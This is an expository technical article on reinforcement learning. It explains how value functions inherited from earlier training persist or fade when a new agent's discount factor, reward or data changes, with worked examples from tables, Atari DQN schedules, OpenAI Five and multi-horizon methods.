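# Reusing value functions from earlier training in reinforcement learning agents

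## Value functions, discount factors and what an agent inherits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a board position or the pixels of a video game), picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the goal of training is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time.

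Many reinforcement learning agents use a value function, an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Good estimates take a lot of computation to learn, so developers often start a new agent from the values of an earlier one. The new agent may train on different data, for a different reward, or with less weight on later rewards. The old estimates can speed up its training or distort it, or a few updates may erase them.

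### Rewards, discounting and the horizon

The return is the sum of the rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours policies that reach their goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also interpret γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, in which case the agent can expect roughly 1/(1 − γ) more steps.

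The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10 steps at a gamma of 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. It is a rough measure rather than a cut-off, since a reward that far away still counts for more than a third of its value. *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, a theoretical paper on discounting, calls this quantity the "quasi-horizon". It also uses a stricter measure, the distance beyond which all remaining rewards together carry at most half of the total weight.

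| Gamma | 1/(1 − γ) | Half-weight horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 14 steps | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |

When the discount factor gamma is 0, an agent values only the immediate reward. Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic, though "myopic" has other senses once an agent has a training history.

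The best discount factor, gamma, depends on the task. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained simple agents in grid worlds and compared discount factors. When the agent had to gather 40 scattered items, effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps did best. When it had to reach a large prize before a time limit and then pick up small ones, the best horizon was 128 steps. A developer who moves an agent to a new task therefore has an engineering reason to change its gamma, even without wanting to make the agent more short-sighted.

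### How agents learn values

The state-value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. Q is more convenient for choosing actions because the agent can compare them without a model of where each one leads. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. An epsilon-greedy agent usually does the same, but with a small probability epsilon it picks an action at random, so that it keeps trying actions whose current Q-values are low.

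The standard way to learn Q from experience is Q-learning. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and η is the learning rate. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Only r in that target comes from the world, and the rest is another of the agent's estimates, which is why the procedure is called bootstrapping.

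Murphy works through an example of a corridor of three squares, with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end. All values start at zero, gamma is 0.9, and each update sets a square's value equal to its target. In the first episode the agent reaches the reward, and the last square's value becomes 1. In the second, the middle square's value becomes 0.9 times the last square's value, or 0.9. In the third, the first square's value becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The reward's effect spreads back one square per episode and is multiplied by gamma at each step.

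The next state's value enters the target in the same way whether the agent learned it or inherited it from a predecessor. *Short-to-Long* (2026), a paper on training with several discount factors, derives that for longer targets, a change in the values k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, so a lower γ reduces its effect on the target.

The corridor also shows how much the values depend on gamma when the world and the reward stay the same. In the middle square, with a gamma of 0.9, going forward is worth 0.9 and going back is worth 0.73, so an agent that picks the higher value walks toward the exit. With a gamma of 0, both directions are worth 0. With a gamma of 1, both are worth 1, since the agent can step back and still reach the exit later. In these last two cases, the agent can't use the values to choose a direction.

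A table can store the values for a corridor. For larger problems, a neural network stores them in its weights, so an update for one state also changes the values of others. DQN, which made this approach famous by learning Atari games from screen pixels, used a replay buffer and a target network to keep training stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) summarises both. The replay buffer stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), which training samples at random. The target network is a copy of the Q-network that supplies the bootstrapped part of the target. The copy stays fixed for a set number of steps and is then updated to match the current Q-network. Some later systems instead use a slow moving average of the weights. With either method, even an agent with no predecessor learns from a slightly out-of-date version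 of its own values.

Comparing Q-values to find the best action is awkward when actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot arm. Actor-critic methods instead train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values. If r + γV(s′) is greater than V(s), the action went better than the critic estimated, and the update makes that action more probable. Once training ends, the actor can run without the critic, so old value estimates can shape an agent's behaviour even if the deployed program doesn't contain them.

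### What an earlier agent leaves behind

In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) point out that large systems are seldom trained from scratch. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a human-like level, trained for ten months while its developers kept changing the code and the environment. They kept the trained network through those changes because restarting each time would have cost too much.

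In a warm start, the developer initializes a new agent's critic with the weights of an earlier agent's critic. Training begins from the old values and can overwrite them. If the developer also loads the old target network, or copies the loaded critic into a new target network, the training targets will include old values until the target network is first refreshed.

A new agent can inherit the old agent's actor weights. These encode the behavior learned using the old value function, but contain no value estimates. Even with an untrained critic, the new agent therefore starts out behaving as the old one did.

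An earlier agent can pass on its stored transitions. *Replay across Experiments* (2023) does this by loading data from earlier experiments into the replay buffer of each new one. A single-step transition contains no value estimate, so the new training can compute targets from it with any discount factor. But some agents learn from several steps at a time, and Murphy notes that they can store the discounted sum of those steps' rewards as a single number, which depends on the old discount factor.

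Finally, the new training may keep using the old value function without updating it, for example as a term in the reward. Unlike an inherited critic, this frozen value function does not change with new experience, so any errors in it remain.

Earlier and later training can differ in their data, reward or discount factor. If only the data changes, the old value function still estimates the right quantity, but it may be badly wrong in states the old data never covered. If the reward changes, the old values add up rewards the agent is no longer trained to maximize. If the discount factor changes, the old values give future rewards the wrong weights, and the error is largest in states where much of the value comes from distant rewards.

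Bootstrapping makes this more than a problem of poor starting guesses. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) studies agents that learn one task using data from similar ones, and traces the difficulty to the continuation value, the part of the target that represents everything after the next state. Naive transfer can fail even between tasks with similar rewards and dynamics, because each one-step target contains a summary of the whole future under the other task. An old value function is also such a summary, which raises the question of when it continues to affect an agent that now trains on a new, shorter objective.

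### Old numbers and old behaviour

Samiei and colleagues describe a fork where the left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch pays nothing for four steps and then 200. With a discount factor of γ, the right branch is worth 200γ⁴ at the fork. That is 131.22 when γ is 0.9 and 0.32 when γ is 0.2, so a far-sighted agent should go right and a short-sighted one should go left. The preference flips when γ is about 0.47.

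Suppose a new agent with a gamma of 0.2 inherits the table that an old agent learned at 0.9. In each round it updates every state on the right-hand branch once, replacing the old value with the full target computed from the previous round's values. After one round the value of the right branch has dropped from 131.22 to 29.16, but the agent still turns right because 29.16 is more than the 10 for turning left. After the second round the value is 6.48 and the agent turns left. Its estimate is still about twenty times too high, but the error no longer affects its choice at this fork.

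Old values can persist as numbers, when the estimates still differ from what fresh training would have produced, and in behaviour, when the agent still acts differently because of them. Adding 50 to the value of every action in a state makes all those estimates wrong but doesn't change the greedy choice there. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that if Q-learning overestimated all values uniformly, the policy should be no worse. In practice the errors differ between states and actions, and bootstrapping then spreads false information about which states are better than others. Even a constant error within one state can affect choices elsewhere, because the next update will make actions that lead into that state look better than their alternatives.

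The effect of inherited values also depends on how the agent turns values into actions. A greedy agent uses only the order of the values, so halving them all doesn't change its choices. A Boltzmann agent is more likely to choose an action the further its value is above the others. In Murphy's example, two actions have estimated values of 4.9 and 5.1. An epsilon-greedy agent with an epsilon of 0.1 takes the better one 95 percent of the time, while a Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 takes it 55 percent of the time. If a Boltzmann agent inherits values on too large a scale, it favors the highest-valued action too strongly, even when the order of the values is right.

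Small changes in value estimates can also change an agent's actions in many states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that, in a typical run of DQN on Atari, a single gradient update changes the greedy action in about 10 percent of states. Much of this change may be unnecessary, but it means that a new agent can stop copying its predecessor in many states long before its values have changed much. It also means that a changed action is weak evidence that the agent has learned the new objective.

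An unchanged action can be just as uninformative. Samiei and colleagues describe a second fork, where left again pays 10 but right pays 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 4.50 whether γ is 0.9 or 0.1. An agent whose γ drops from 0.9 to 0.1 should therefore keep going left, and its correct values at the fork don't change. Anything new it has learned would show up only a step further down the right branch, where the correct value rises from 5 to 45.

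## How old values fade when the discount factor is lowered

A lower discount factor can make an agent better at its original task. In Tetris, a line counts the same whenever it is cleared, so the natural discount factor, or gamma, is 1. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer found that a program cleared about 4,000 lines per game when trained with a gamma of 1, and slightly more than 20,000 with gammas between 0.84 and 0.88. If a developer lowers gamma partway through training, the agent starts with values it learned under the old one.

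Simple arithmetic shows how fast old values fade if the agent keeps them in a lookup table, but it is not exact for neural networks.

### The gap between old and new values

Let Rmax be the size of the largest reward, ignoring its sign. When gamma changes, the optimal value of a state, or of an action in a state, changes by at most

|old gamma − new gamma| × Rmax / ((1 − old gamma)(1 − new gamma))

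Petrik and Scherrer prove this by splitting the change in two and bounding D, the largest gap between the old and new values. They first keep the old values and change only the gamma that multiplies them in the target, r + γV(s′). This moves the target by at most the difference in gamma times the largest old value, which can't exceed Rmax / (1 − old gamma). They then keep the new gamma and replace the old next-state values with the new ones. These differ by at most D, so the target moves by at most new gamma × D. D is therefore no larger than the sum of these two amounts, and solving for D gives the formula.

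When gamma drops from 0.99 to 0.9 and Rmax is 1, the bound on the change in value is 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 90. A task that gives a reward of 1 on every step reaches this bound, because its value falls from 100 to 10. Most tasks stay well below it. If the reward of 1 comes only on every tenth step, the value just before a reward falls from about 10.5 to 1.5, a gap of 9.

Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, tighten the bound by using the task's actual values instead of its largest reward. The gap between the values at two gammas is at most the difference in gamma, divided by 1 minus the higher gamma, times the largest value at one gamma or the other, whichever is smaller. For the task that gives a reward on every tenth step, this bound is 9 × 1.54, or about 14, compared with 90 from the older formula.

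In that same task, the value of every state falls by about 9, so the differences between states hardly change. A greedy agent chooses its actions based on those differences and the immediate rewards. Feinberg and He bound the change in these differences separately, using how much the possible next states overlap. If the next-state distributions of any two actions, taken in any two states, overlap by at least half, then lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 changes the difference between two states' values by at most 9 percent of the spread between the best and the worst state. The bound is much weaker in a deterministic world, where two actions can lead to entirely different states.

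The best policy can also stay the same when the values change. Feinberg and He restate a known result that, with finitely many states and actions, the set of optimal policies changes at only finitely many discount factors. In the first fork from Samiei and colleagues, which gives a reward of 10 immediately on the left or 200 after four steps on the right, it changes only near 0.47. An agent whose discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.6 inherits a value for the right branch that is about five times too high, but it still chooses the better branch.

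### How many updates it takes

If each training sweep replaces every entry in the table with its full target, then each sweep shrinks the largest error in the inherited values to at most new gamma times its previous size. After k sweeps, at most (new gamma)ᵏ of it remains. This follows from comparing the inherited table with one that already holds the correct new values, which a sweep leaves unchanged. The targets computed from the two tables contain the same rewards, so they differ only by new gamma times the difference between the best next values. That difference can't be larger than the largest difference between matching entries of the two tables.

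*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on discount factors that vary between states, proves the same rate for the values of a fixed policy, from any starting table. The old gamma affects the size of the initial error but not the guaranteed rate.

Most agents use a learning rate (step size) a below 1, so each update keeps 1 − a of the old entry and replaces the rest. The part kept carries the old error in full, and the part replaced carries at most new gamma times that error. Each sweep therefore leaves at most 1 − a(1 − new gamma) of the error.

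| New gamma | Sweeps until at most 1% of the error remains | The same with a step size of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 459 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 4,603 |

In the task that gives a reward of 1 on every step, the correct value at a gamma of 0.9 is 10. The inherited value of 100 falls to 91 after one full sweep, 41 after ten, and 10.9 after 44.

After k full sweeps, the table holds the values of an agent that applies the new gamma to the next k steps and the old gamma to everything beyond them. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the remaining error under a fixed policy. After k sweeps, the difference between two tables at a given state is their original difference k steps later, multiplied by the discount factors along the way. Each sweep therefore moves the influence of the old values one step further into the future. If every episode ends within 20 steps,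 20 full sweeps remove that influence completely, even at a gamma of 0.99, because the value after the end of an episode is zero from the start.

A developer could also lower gamma gradually. Wang and colleagues show that the error after each round is then at most a reduced fraction of the previous error plus an amount proportional to the latest change in gamma. The error therefore shrinks to zero if the changes in gamma do. But old values can last longer under a gradual schedule, because the early sweeps use a higher gamma. In the task that gives a reward of 1 on every step, nine sweeps at 0.9 reduce the value from 100 to 45. Nine sweeps that lower gamma from 0.98 to 0.9 in steps of 0.01 reduce it only to 64.

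With a new gamma of 0, the target is just the immediate reward, and after n visits to an entry, (1 − a)ⁿ of its old error remains, where a is the step size. At a step size of 0.1, more than half the error is gone after seven visits. Some algorithms erase old values faster. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) builds on UCB-H, a table-based method whose step size is 1 at an entry's first update, so a single visit erases the starting value.

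These counts hold only if the updates happen. An agent that learns from its own actions updates only the entries it visits, and the inherited values influence which entries it visits.

### Optimism corrects itself and pessimism does not

In an invented example, an agent chooses between A and B. In the first version, A gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while B gives nothing now and 1 on every later step. The second version reverses the signs, so A gives −1 now and B gives −1 on every later step. Choosing A in the second version is like paying for a repair to avoid a recurring fine.

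The old gamma is 0.9, the new gamma is 0 and the step size is 0.1. Only the first reward now counts toward the return, so the new training can send the agent back to the choice after a single step.

| | Gains: A | Gains: B | Costs: A | Costs: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward now | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Reward on every later step | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Inherited Q (gamma 0.9) | 1 | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Correct Q (gamma 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
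| Q after greedy training | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | −9 |

With gains, the greedy agent starts with B, because B's value is 9 and A's is 1. Each try gives a reward of 0 and lowers B's value by 10%. B's value is 1.09 after 20 tries and 0.98 after 21, at which point the agent switches to A for good. B's value then stays at 0.98 when it should be 0, but this error no longer affects the agent's choice.

With negative rewards, the greedy agent starts with A, because −1 is higher than −9. A gives a reward of −1, exactly as the table predicts, so no value changes. The agent never tries B, so it never learns that B carries no immediate penalty, which is all that now counts. Its behavior stays far-sighted indefinitely, as it keeps accepting −1 to avoid later penalties that its training objective ignores.

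Random exploration leads the agent to prefer B, but slowly. If the agent picks at random 10 percent of the time, it tries B on 5 percent of its visits. B again needs 21 tries to overtake A, which takes about 420 visits. When the rewards are gains, the same agent needs about 22 visits. A Boltzmann agent takes much longer because B's value starts so far below A's. At a temperature of 1, it needs about 5,400 visits on average, and more than half of them pass before it first tries B.

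The length of the old horizon matters far less than how often the agent tries the action. With an old gamma of 0.99, B's inherited value is 99 or −99 instead of 9 or −9, but the number of tries needed rises only from 21 to 44. Each try removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so an error eleven times as large takes about twice as many tries.

The same asymmetry appears in agents with no predecessor. Rashid and colleagues describe a single state with two actions, one with a reward of 0.1 and the other with a reward of 1, where both values start at zero. A greedy agent picks one at random, and because that action's value then rises above zero, the agent repeats it for ever, so it settles on the better action only by luck. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, which mainly shows that starting values act like a certain kind of added reward, Wiewiora (2003)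 notes that an agent searching for a goal may need time exponential in the number of states and actions if its Q-values start too low. In deterministic environments, values that start high enough keep the search time polynomial.

Inherited values that are too high correct themselves because they lead the agent to try the overvalued actions. Suppose rewards are fixed and immediate, and no inherited value is too low. The agent settles on an action only once that action's estimated value is close to its true value and still higher than the other estimates. The other actions' true values are no higher than their estimates, so none of those actions can be much better. The argument is weaker when rewards are random, because a few unlucky tries can push a good action's estimate below its true value. The agent may then avoid that action, as it might if the inherited value had been too low.

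When gamma is lowered, the old values are optimistic (too high) if all rewards are positive or zero, because they give future rewards more weight than the new values do. They are pessimistic (too low) if all rewards are negative. In tasks with both positive and negative rewards, the old values can be too high in some states and too low in others.

A developer can turn the second case into the first by adding the same number to every entry. In the version with negative rewards, adding 9 turns −1 and −9 into 8 and 0. The agent still starts with A, but each try lowers A's value. After 21 tries it drops just below 0, and the agent correctly switches to B. The number 9 is the gap bound for a drop in the discount factor from 0.9 to 0 with an Rmax of 1, and adding that bound guarantees that no inherited value is too low. The drawback is that many poor actions now look attractive until the agent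 has tried them repeatedly, and in a large table this can waste more effort than the old values saved.

Rashid and colleagues instead leave the Q-values unchanged and add a bonus, C / (N + 1)ᴹ, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and C and M are constants. Their agent uses the raised values both to choose actions and to compute targets. They prove that this method explores efficiently when values are stored in a table, and that without the bonus in action selection the agent's losses can keep growing in proportion to time. For rewards of at most 1, they suggest a C of 1 / (1 − gamma), which is enough to lift a value that starts at zero above any possible return, but an inherited value can be far below zero. In the costs version, their formula gives a C of 1, but B needs a bonus of more than 8 to be tried once, and the bonus must then shrink slowly enough for B to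 get the other 20 tries it needs.

### Old values that leak in from states without updates

If gamma is lowered to 0, each entry in the value table depends only on its own rewards. At any higher gamma, it also depends on the values of the next states, some of which the agent may never update.

In the task that pays 1 on every step, lowering gamma from 0.99 to 0.9 again reduces the correct value of each state from 100 to 10. If the agent can reach a state but never updates its value, that value stays at 100. The state before it then settles at 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91, the one before that at 82.9, and a state k steps away at 10 + 90 × 0.9ᵏ. The sweeps produced the same numbers, with k counting sweeps instead of steps between states. Here, however, further training doesn't reduce the error, because the updates converge to these values. A state ten steps away still has about four times the correct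 value, and the error falls below 1 percent of its original size only for states at least 44 steps away.

Developers often cut training episodes short after a fixed number of steps and restart the agent to give it more varied experience. The agent takes no action in the last state it reaches, so that visit provides no reward for updating the state's value. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend bootstrapping at the cut if the real task would go on. The final target is then r + γV(s′), as at any other step, and it is r alone only when the environment itself ends the episode. With this method, a simulated one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

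Bootstrapping where an episode is cut off also brings old values into the updates if the agent never gets past that point. In the fork example from Samiei and colleagues, the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.2. If every training episode starts at the fork and stops after one step, the first state on the right keeps its old value of 145.8. The right branch therefore stays at 29.16, its value after one full sweep of updates, and the agent keeps turning right. With two-step episodes, the first state on the right is updated, the value of the right branch settles at 6.48, and the agent turns left. In general, h-step episodes from a fixed start give the fork the same values as h full sweeps, however long training lasts.

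This optimistic error persists because the agent keeps acting on it, but every episode ends before the agent gets the experience that would correct it.

Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and that an agent with short episodes and a fixed start may be unable to explore enough to get them. They suggest varying the starting states, as they did in a small grid world with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one, a penalty of 1 per move and episodes of at most three steps. Episodes could start in any cell except the two goals, so every cell whose value mattered received updates. The agent that bootstrapped when the time limit ended an episode learned to head for the larger reward from anywhere, although most episodes were too short for it to get there from far away.

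The developer could stop the leak by treating the cut as a real ending and using r alone as the target, but this introduces a different error. The same cell is sometimes the last one in an episode and sometimes not, so its updates use two different targets and its value settles at an average. In the grid world, the agent trained this way headed for the nearest goal, whichever it was. A low new gamma reduces the error for states far from any cut, because the missing rewards would have counted for little there.

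Old values that are too pessimistic can persist indefinitely. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and gamma is lowered from 0.99 to 0.9. A region that the agent hasn't entered since the change keeps its old value of −100, although the correct value is now −10. The agent therefore estimates the return from entering the region as −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91. It stays out as long as it has an action with a higher estimated value, so the region gets no updates and continues to lower the value of every action that leads there.

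Bootstrapping does not have to preserve old values. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) replaces the discounted sum over an endless future with a separate value function for each number of steps ahead. The one-step values learn from rewards alone, the two-step values bootstrap from the one-step values, and so on. No value function bootstraps from itself, and the chain ends in a zero-step value that is exactly 0 in every state, visited or not. If the longest horizon is no longer than the training episodes and the agent keeps trying every action along the way, the starting state's values eventually retain nothing from earlier training. In states closer to where episodes are cut off, the longer-horizon values can still depend on entries that training never updates.

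This takes extra storage and computation because the agent needs one table per step of its horizon. With an Rmax of 1, it needs 44 tables to match the values of an ordinary agent with a gamma of 0.9 to within 0.1.

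## Changing the discount factor while a neural network trains

Developers who change the discount factor of a deep reinforcement learning agent during training nearly always raise it. They begin with a short horizon, whose values are easier to learn, and lengthen it as the agent improves. After each change, the network still predicts values for the old discount factor and bootstraps from those predictions.

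### Rising discount factors on Atari

François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN on Atari games and raised gamma after every 250,000 steps:

new gamma = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − old gamma)

Each increase lengthens the effective horizon by about 2 percent. Gamma reached 0.99 after 80 increases, or 20 million steps, so it must have started near 0.95, and the horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100. The baseline was ordinary DQN with a constant gamma of 0.99. The scores at 20 million steps are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

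| Game | Constant gamma, 20M steps | Rising gamma, 20M steps | Constant gamma, 50M steps | Rising gamma, 50M steps | Rising gamma and falling learning rate, 50M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
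| Breakout | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 | 423 |

The result is clearest on Q-bert. At 20 million steps, the worst run with a rising gamma scored 12,828 and the best run with a constant gamma scored 8,262. By 50 million steps the constant-gamma agent had nearly caught up, so the schedule mostly sped up learning. The later scores are less reliable because they seem to come from single runs.

On Seaquest, the average combines very different scores. Two of the five runs with a rising gamma scored above 11,000, while the other three scored about 2,580, which is worse than every run with a constant gamma. François-Lavet and colleagues warn that a low discount factor can reduce exploration, because it reduces errors in the values, which also lead an agent to try new actions. The agent may then settle for a mediocre strategy. In one Seaquest run, the agent escaped from such a strategy after a simple rule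 increased its share of random actions.

In the rising-gamma runs, gamma was below 0.99 for almost all of the first 20 million steps. The experiment had no runs with a constant lower gamma, such as 0.97, so some of the benefit may come from using a lower gamma rather than from raising gamma during training.

When gamma kept rising past 0.99, scores fell sharply and the network greatly overestimated its values. *PBCS* (2020), a paper on combining reinforcement learning with motion planning, offers a partial explanation. It describes an agent in a maze whose network lets high values "leak" through walls to states whose true values are lower. If the agent hits a wall, it stays where it is and gets no reward, so the update lowers the inflated value. As in a table, each update removes less of the error the closer gamma is to 1. A higher gamma therefore makes the network's own errors last longer,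 as it does with inherited errors.

François-Lavet and colleagues got their best results by lowering the learning rate as gamma rose. They started the learning rate at about twice its usual value, reduced it by 2 percent after every 250,000 steps, and held gamma constant once it reached 0.99. The value estimates then fell, which they took as a sign of less overestimation.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presents BBF, an agent that reached human-level scores on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play per game. BBF's gamma rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which lengthens the effective horizon from 33 steps to 333. At the same time, the number of real rewards in each target falls from ten to three. The weight of the bootstrapped value in the target therefore rises from 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74, to 0.997³, or 0.99, so the agent relies more on its own estimates as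 they improve. In tests with 15 runs per game, the rising gamma did better than a fixed one.

BBF also appears to lower gamma repeatedly. Every 40,000 updates, it partly resets its network and restarts the gamma schedule, so gamma drops from 0.997 back to 0.97. But the reset gives the final layers new random weights and moves the earlier layers halfway toward random ones, so BBF provides little evidence about how long old values would last if gamma dropped without a network reset.

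Raising gamma during training doesn't always help. In *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping*, Chau (2021) trained a simulated robot to push objects into the correct bins. Chau suspected that a new network's random value estimates might be far too high and would slow down learning when used in the targets. Chau therefore started gamma at 0, so that the first targets contained only rewards, and raised it to its final value over 10,000 iterations. The schedule made no visible difference to performance. Double Q-learning, which picks the best next action with one network and takes its value from another, had a much larger effect. Without it, the values diverged when gamma was very high.

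### How OpenAI Five lengthened its horizon

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent that beat the world champions in 2019, had a far longer horizon than the Atari agents. Before the main training run began, OpenAI (2018) described a run in which gamma rose from 0.998 to 0.9997. This increased the delay at which a reward loses half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes of game time.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure the horizon as the step length, 0.133 seconds, divided by 1 − gamma. In the main run, the horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds. The longest horizon corresponds to 6,300 steps and a gamma of about 0.99984, the figure given in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). The developers usually spread such changes over one to three days of training.

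The policy learned about most of this long horizon through the critic. OpenAI Five's training method scores an action by adding up the critic's one-step errors after it, with each error weighted at least 5 percent less than the one before. An error 90 steps later, or 12 seconds, has less than 1 percent of the first error's weight. Events minutes later can affect the update only if the critic's values already reflect them. When the developers raised gamma, the critic therefore had to learn the longer horizon before the policy could benefit much from it.

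Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with different horizons. Longer horizons produced higher win rates, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though with diminishing returns. They discuss only longer horizons, and they measured win rates but did not measure how the agent's value estimates changed.

The longest horizons may not have been necessary. A second agent, Rerun, trained from scratch in the final version of the environment with a horizon that rose only from 180 to 360 seconds, yet it won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues conclude that the increase from 360 to 840 seconds was not important.

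### Why lowering gamma is a different problem

For a given policy, the long-horizon value is the short-horizon value plus the extra value that later rewards get from a higher gamma. So an agent that has learned the short-horizon value has learned part of the long-horizon one.

Keeping the old values when the discount factor changes sometimes saves little training. In a task that gives a reward of 1 on every step, the correct value is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. An agent that stores its values in a table needs 448 full sweeps to get from 10 to within 1 of 100, and 459 if it starts from zero, so the old values save only 11 sweeps.

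Deep agents probably benefit mainly from other things that early training provides. The agent already plays well enough to reach later parts of the game, its network has learned to recognize useful features, and its early targets contained less accumulated error. François-Lavet and colleagues attribute the faster learning to greater stability.

When gamma is lowered, the old value gives too much weight to later rewards, and the correction can't be calculated from that value alone. At a gamma of 0.99, for example, a reward of 100 that arrives after 100 steps is worth 36.6, the same as an immediate reward of 36.6. At a gamma of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 0.003, while the immediate one is still worth 36.6. The network therefore has to learn different values for two states that used to have the same one.

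Rescaling works only in special cases. In the task that gives a reward of 1 on every step, multiplying the old values by 0.1 gives exactly the right values for a gamma of 0.9. In the example with the delayed and immediate rewards, it gives 3.66 for both, which is too high for the delayed reward and too low for the immediate one.

Lowering gamma is easier in other ways. Errors in the value estimates shrink faster when gamma is lower, and short-horizon values take less training to learn from scratch. Reusing the old values therefore saves less training, so a developer has less reason to keep them. That may be why published schedules mostly raise gamma.

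A neural network can also correct old values faster or slower than a table would. If lowering gamma reduces all values by about the same amount, a small change in the network's last layer can correct every state at once, including states the agent no longer visits. A table would leave the values of those unvisited states unchanged. But if similar-looking states need different corrections, an update that fixes one state's value can make another's worse. In a maze, for example, updating the value on one side of a wall can wrongly change the value on the other side.

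### Storing several horizons at once

An agent can avoid much of this relearning if it keeps the values for different horizons separate from the start. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, do this with a method called TD(Δ). It learns the value for the lowest gamma, called W₀, and then the difference that each higher gamma makes:

W₁ = V(second gamma) − V(lowest gamma)

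W₂ = V(third gamma) − V(second gamma)

Adding up the first few components gives the value for the corresponding gamma. To lower gamma, the developer leaves out the top components.

The first fork from Samiei and colleagues shows how this works with discount factors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the right branch gives 200 after four steps. The components describe these two branches.

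| | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| W₀, the value at 0.2 | 10 | 0.32 |
| W₁, the difference between 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 25.60 |
| W₂, the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 105.30 |
| Sum, the value at 0.9 | 10 | 131.22 |

With all three components, the agent turns right. Without W₂, the right branch is worth 25.92 and the agent still turns right. Without W₁ as well, the right branch is worth 0.32 and the agent turns left. Removing these components requires no updates, whereas an agent that inherits only the total of 131.22 has to learn the lower value from new targets.

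Each difference has its own bootstrapped target. The immediate reward appears in both of the values being compared, so it cancels out. For W₁, what remains is

(second gamma − lowest gamma) × V(s′) + second gamma × W₁(s′)

where V is the value at the lowest gamma. This has the same form as an ordinary target, with the short-horizon value in place of the reward. One step along the right branch, V is 1.6 and W₁ is 41.6. At the fork, W₁ is therefore 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 41.6 = 25.6, as in the table.

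Information passes only from shorter horizons to longer ones. W₀ never bootstraps from W₁ or W₂, so errors in the long-horizon components can't enter it through its targets.

The short-horizon values still depend on the policy the agent followed. Suppose an agent always turned right at the fork, and a corridor leads there in one step with no reward. At a gamma of 0.2, W₀ gives the fork a value of 0.32, so entering the corridor is worth 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064. Turning left at the fork would give a reward of 10, which would make entering the corridor worth 2. If another action gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the episode, a greedy agent that has just dropped its top components will take that action instead. It never reaches the fork, so its experience doesn't correct the low estimate.

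The actor needs retraining too. In the actor-critic version of TD(Δ), the actor learns from the sum of all components at the highest gamma. Dropping components changes the critic immediately, but the actor behaves as before until new updates change it.

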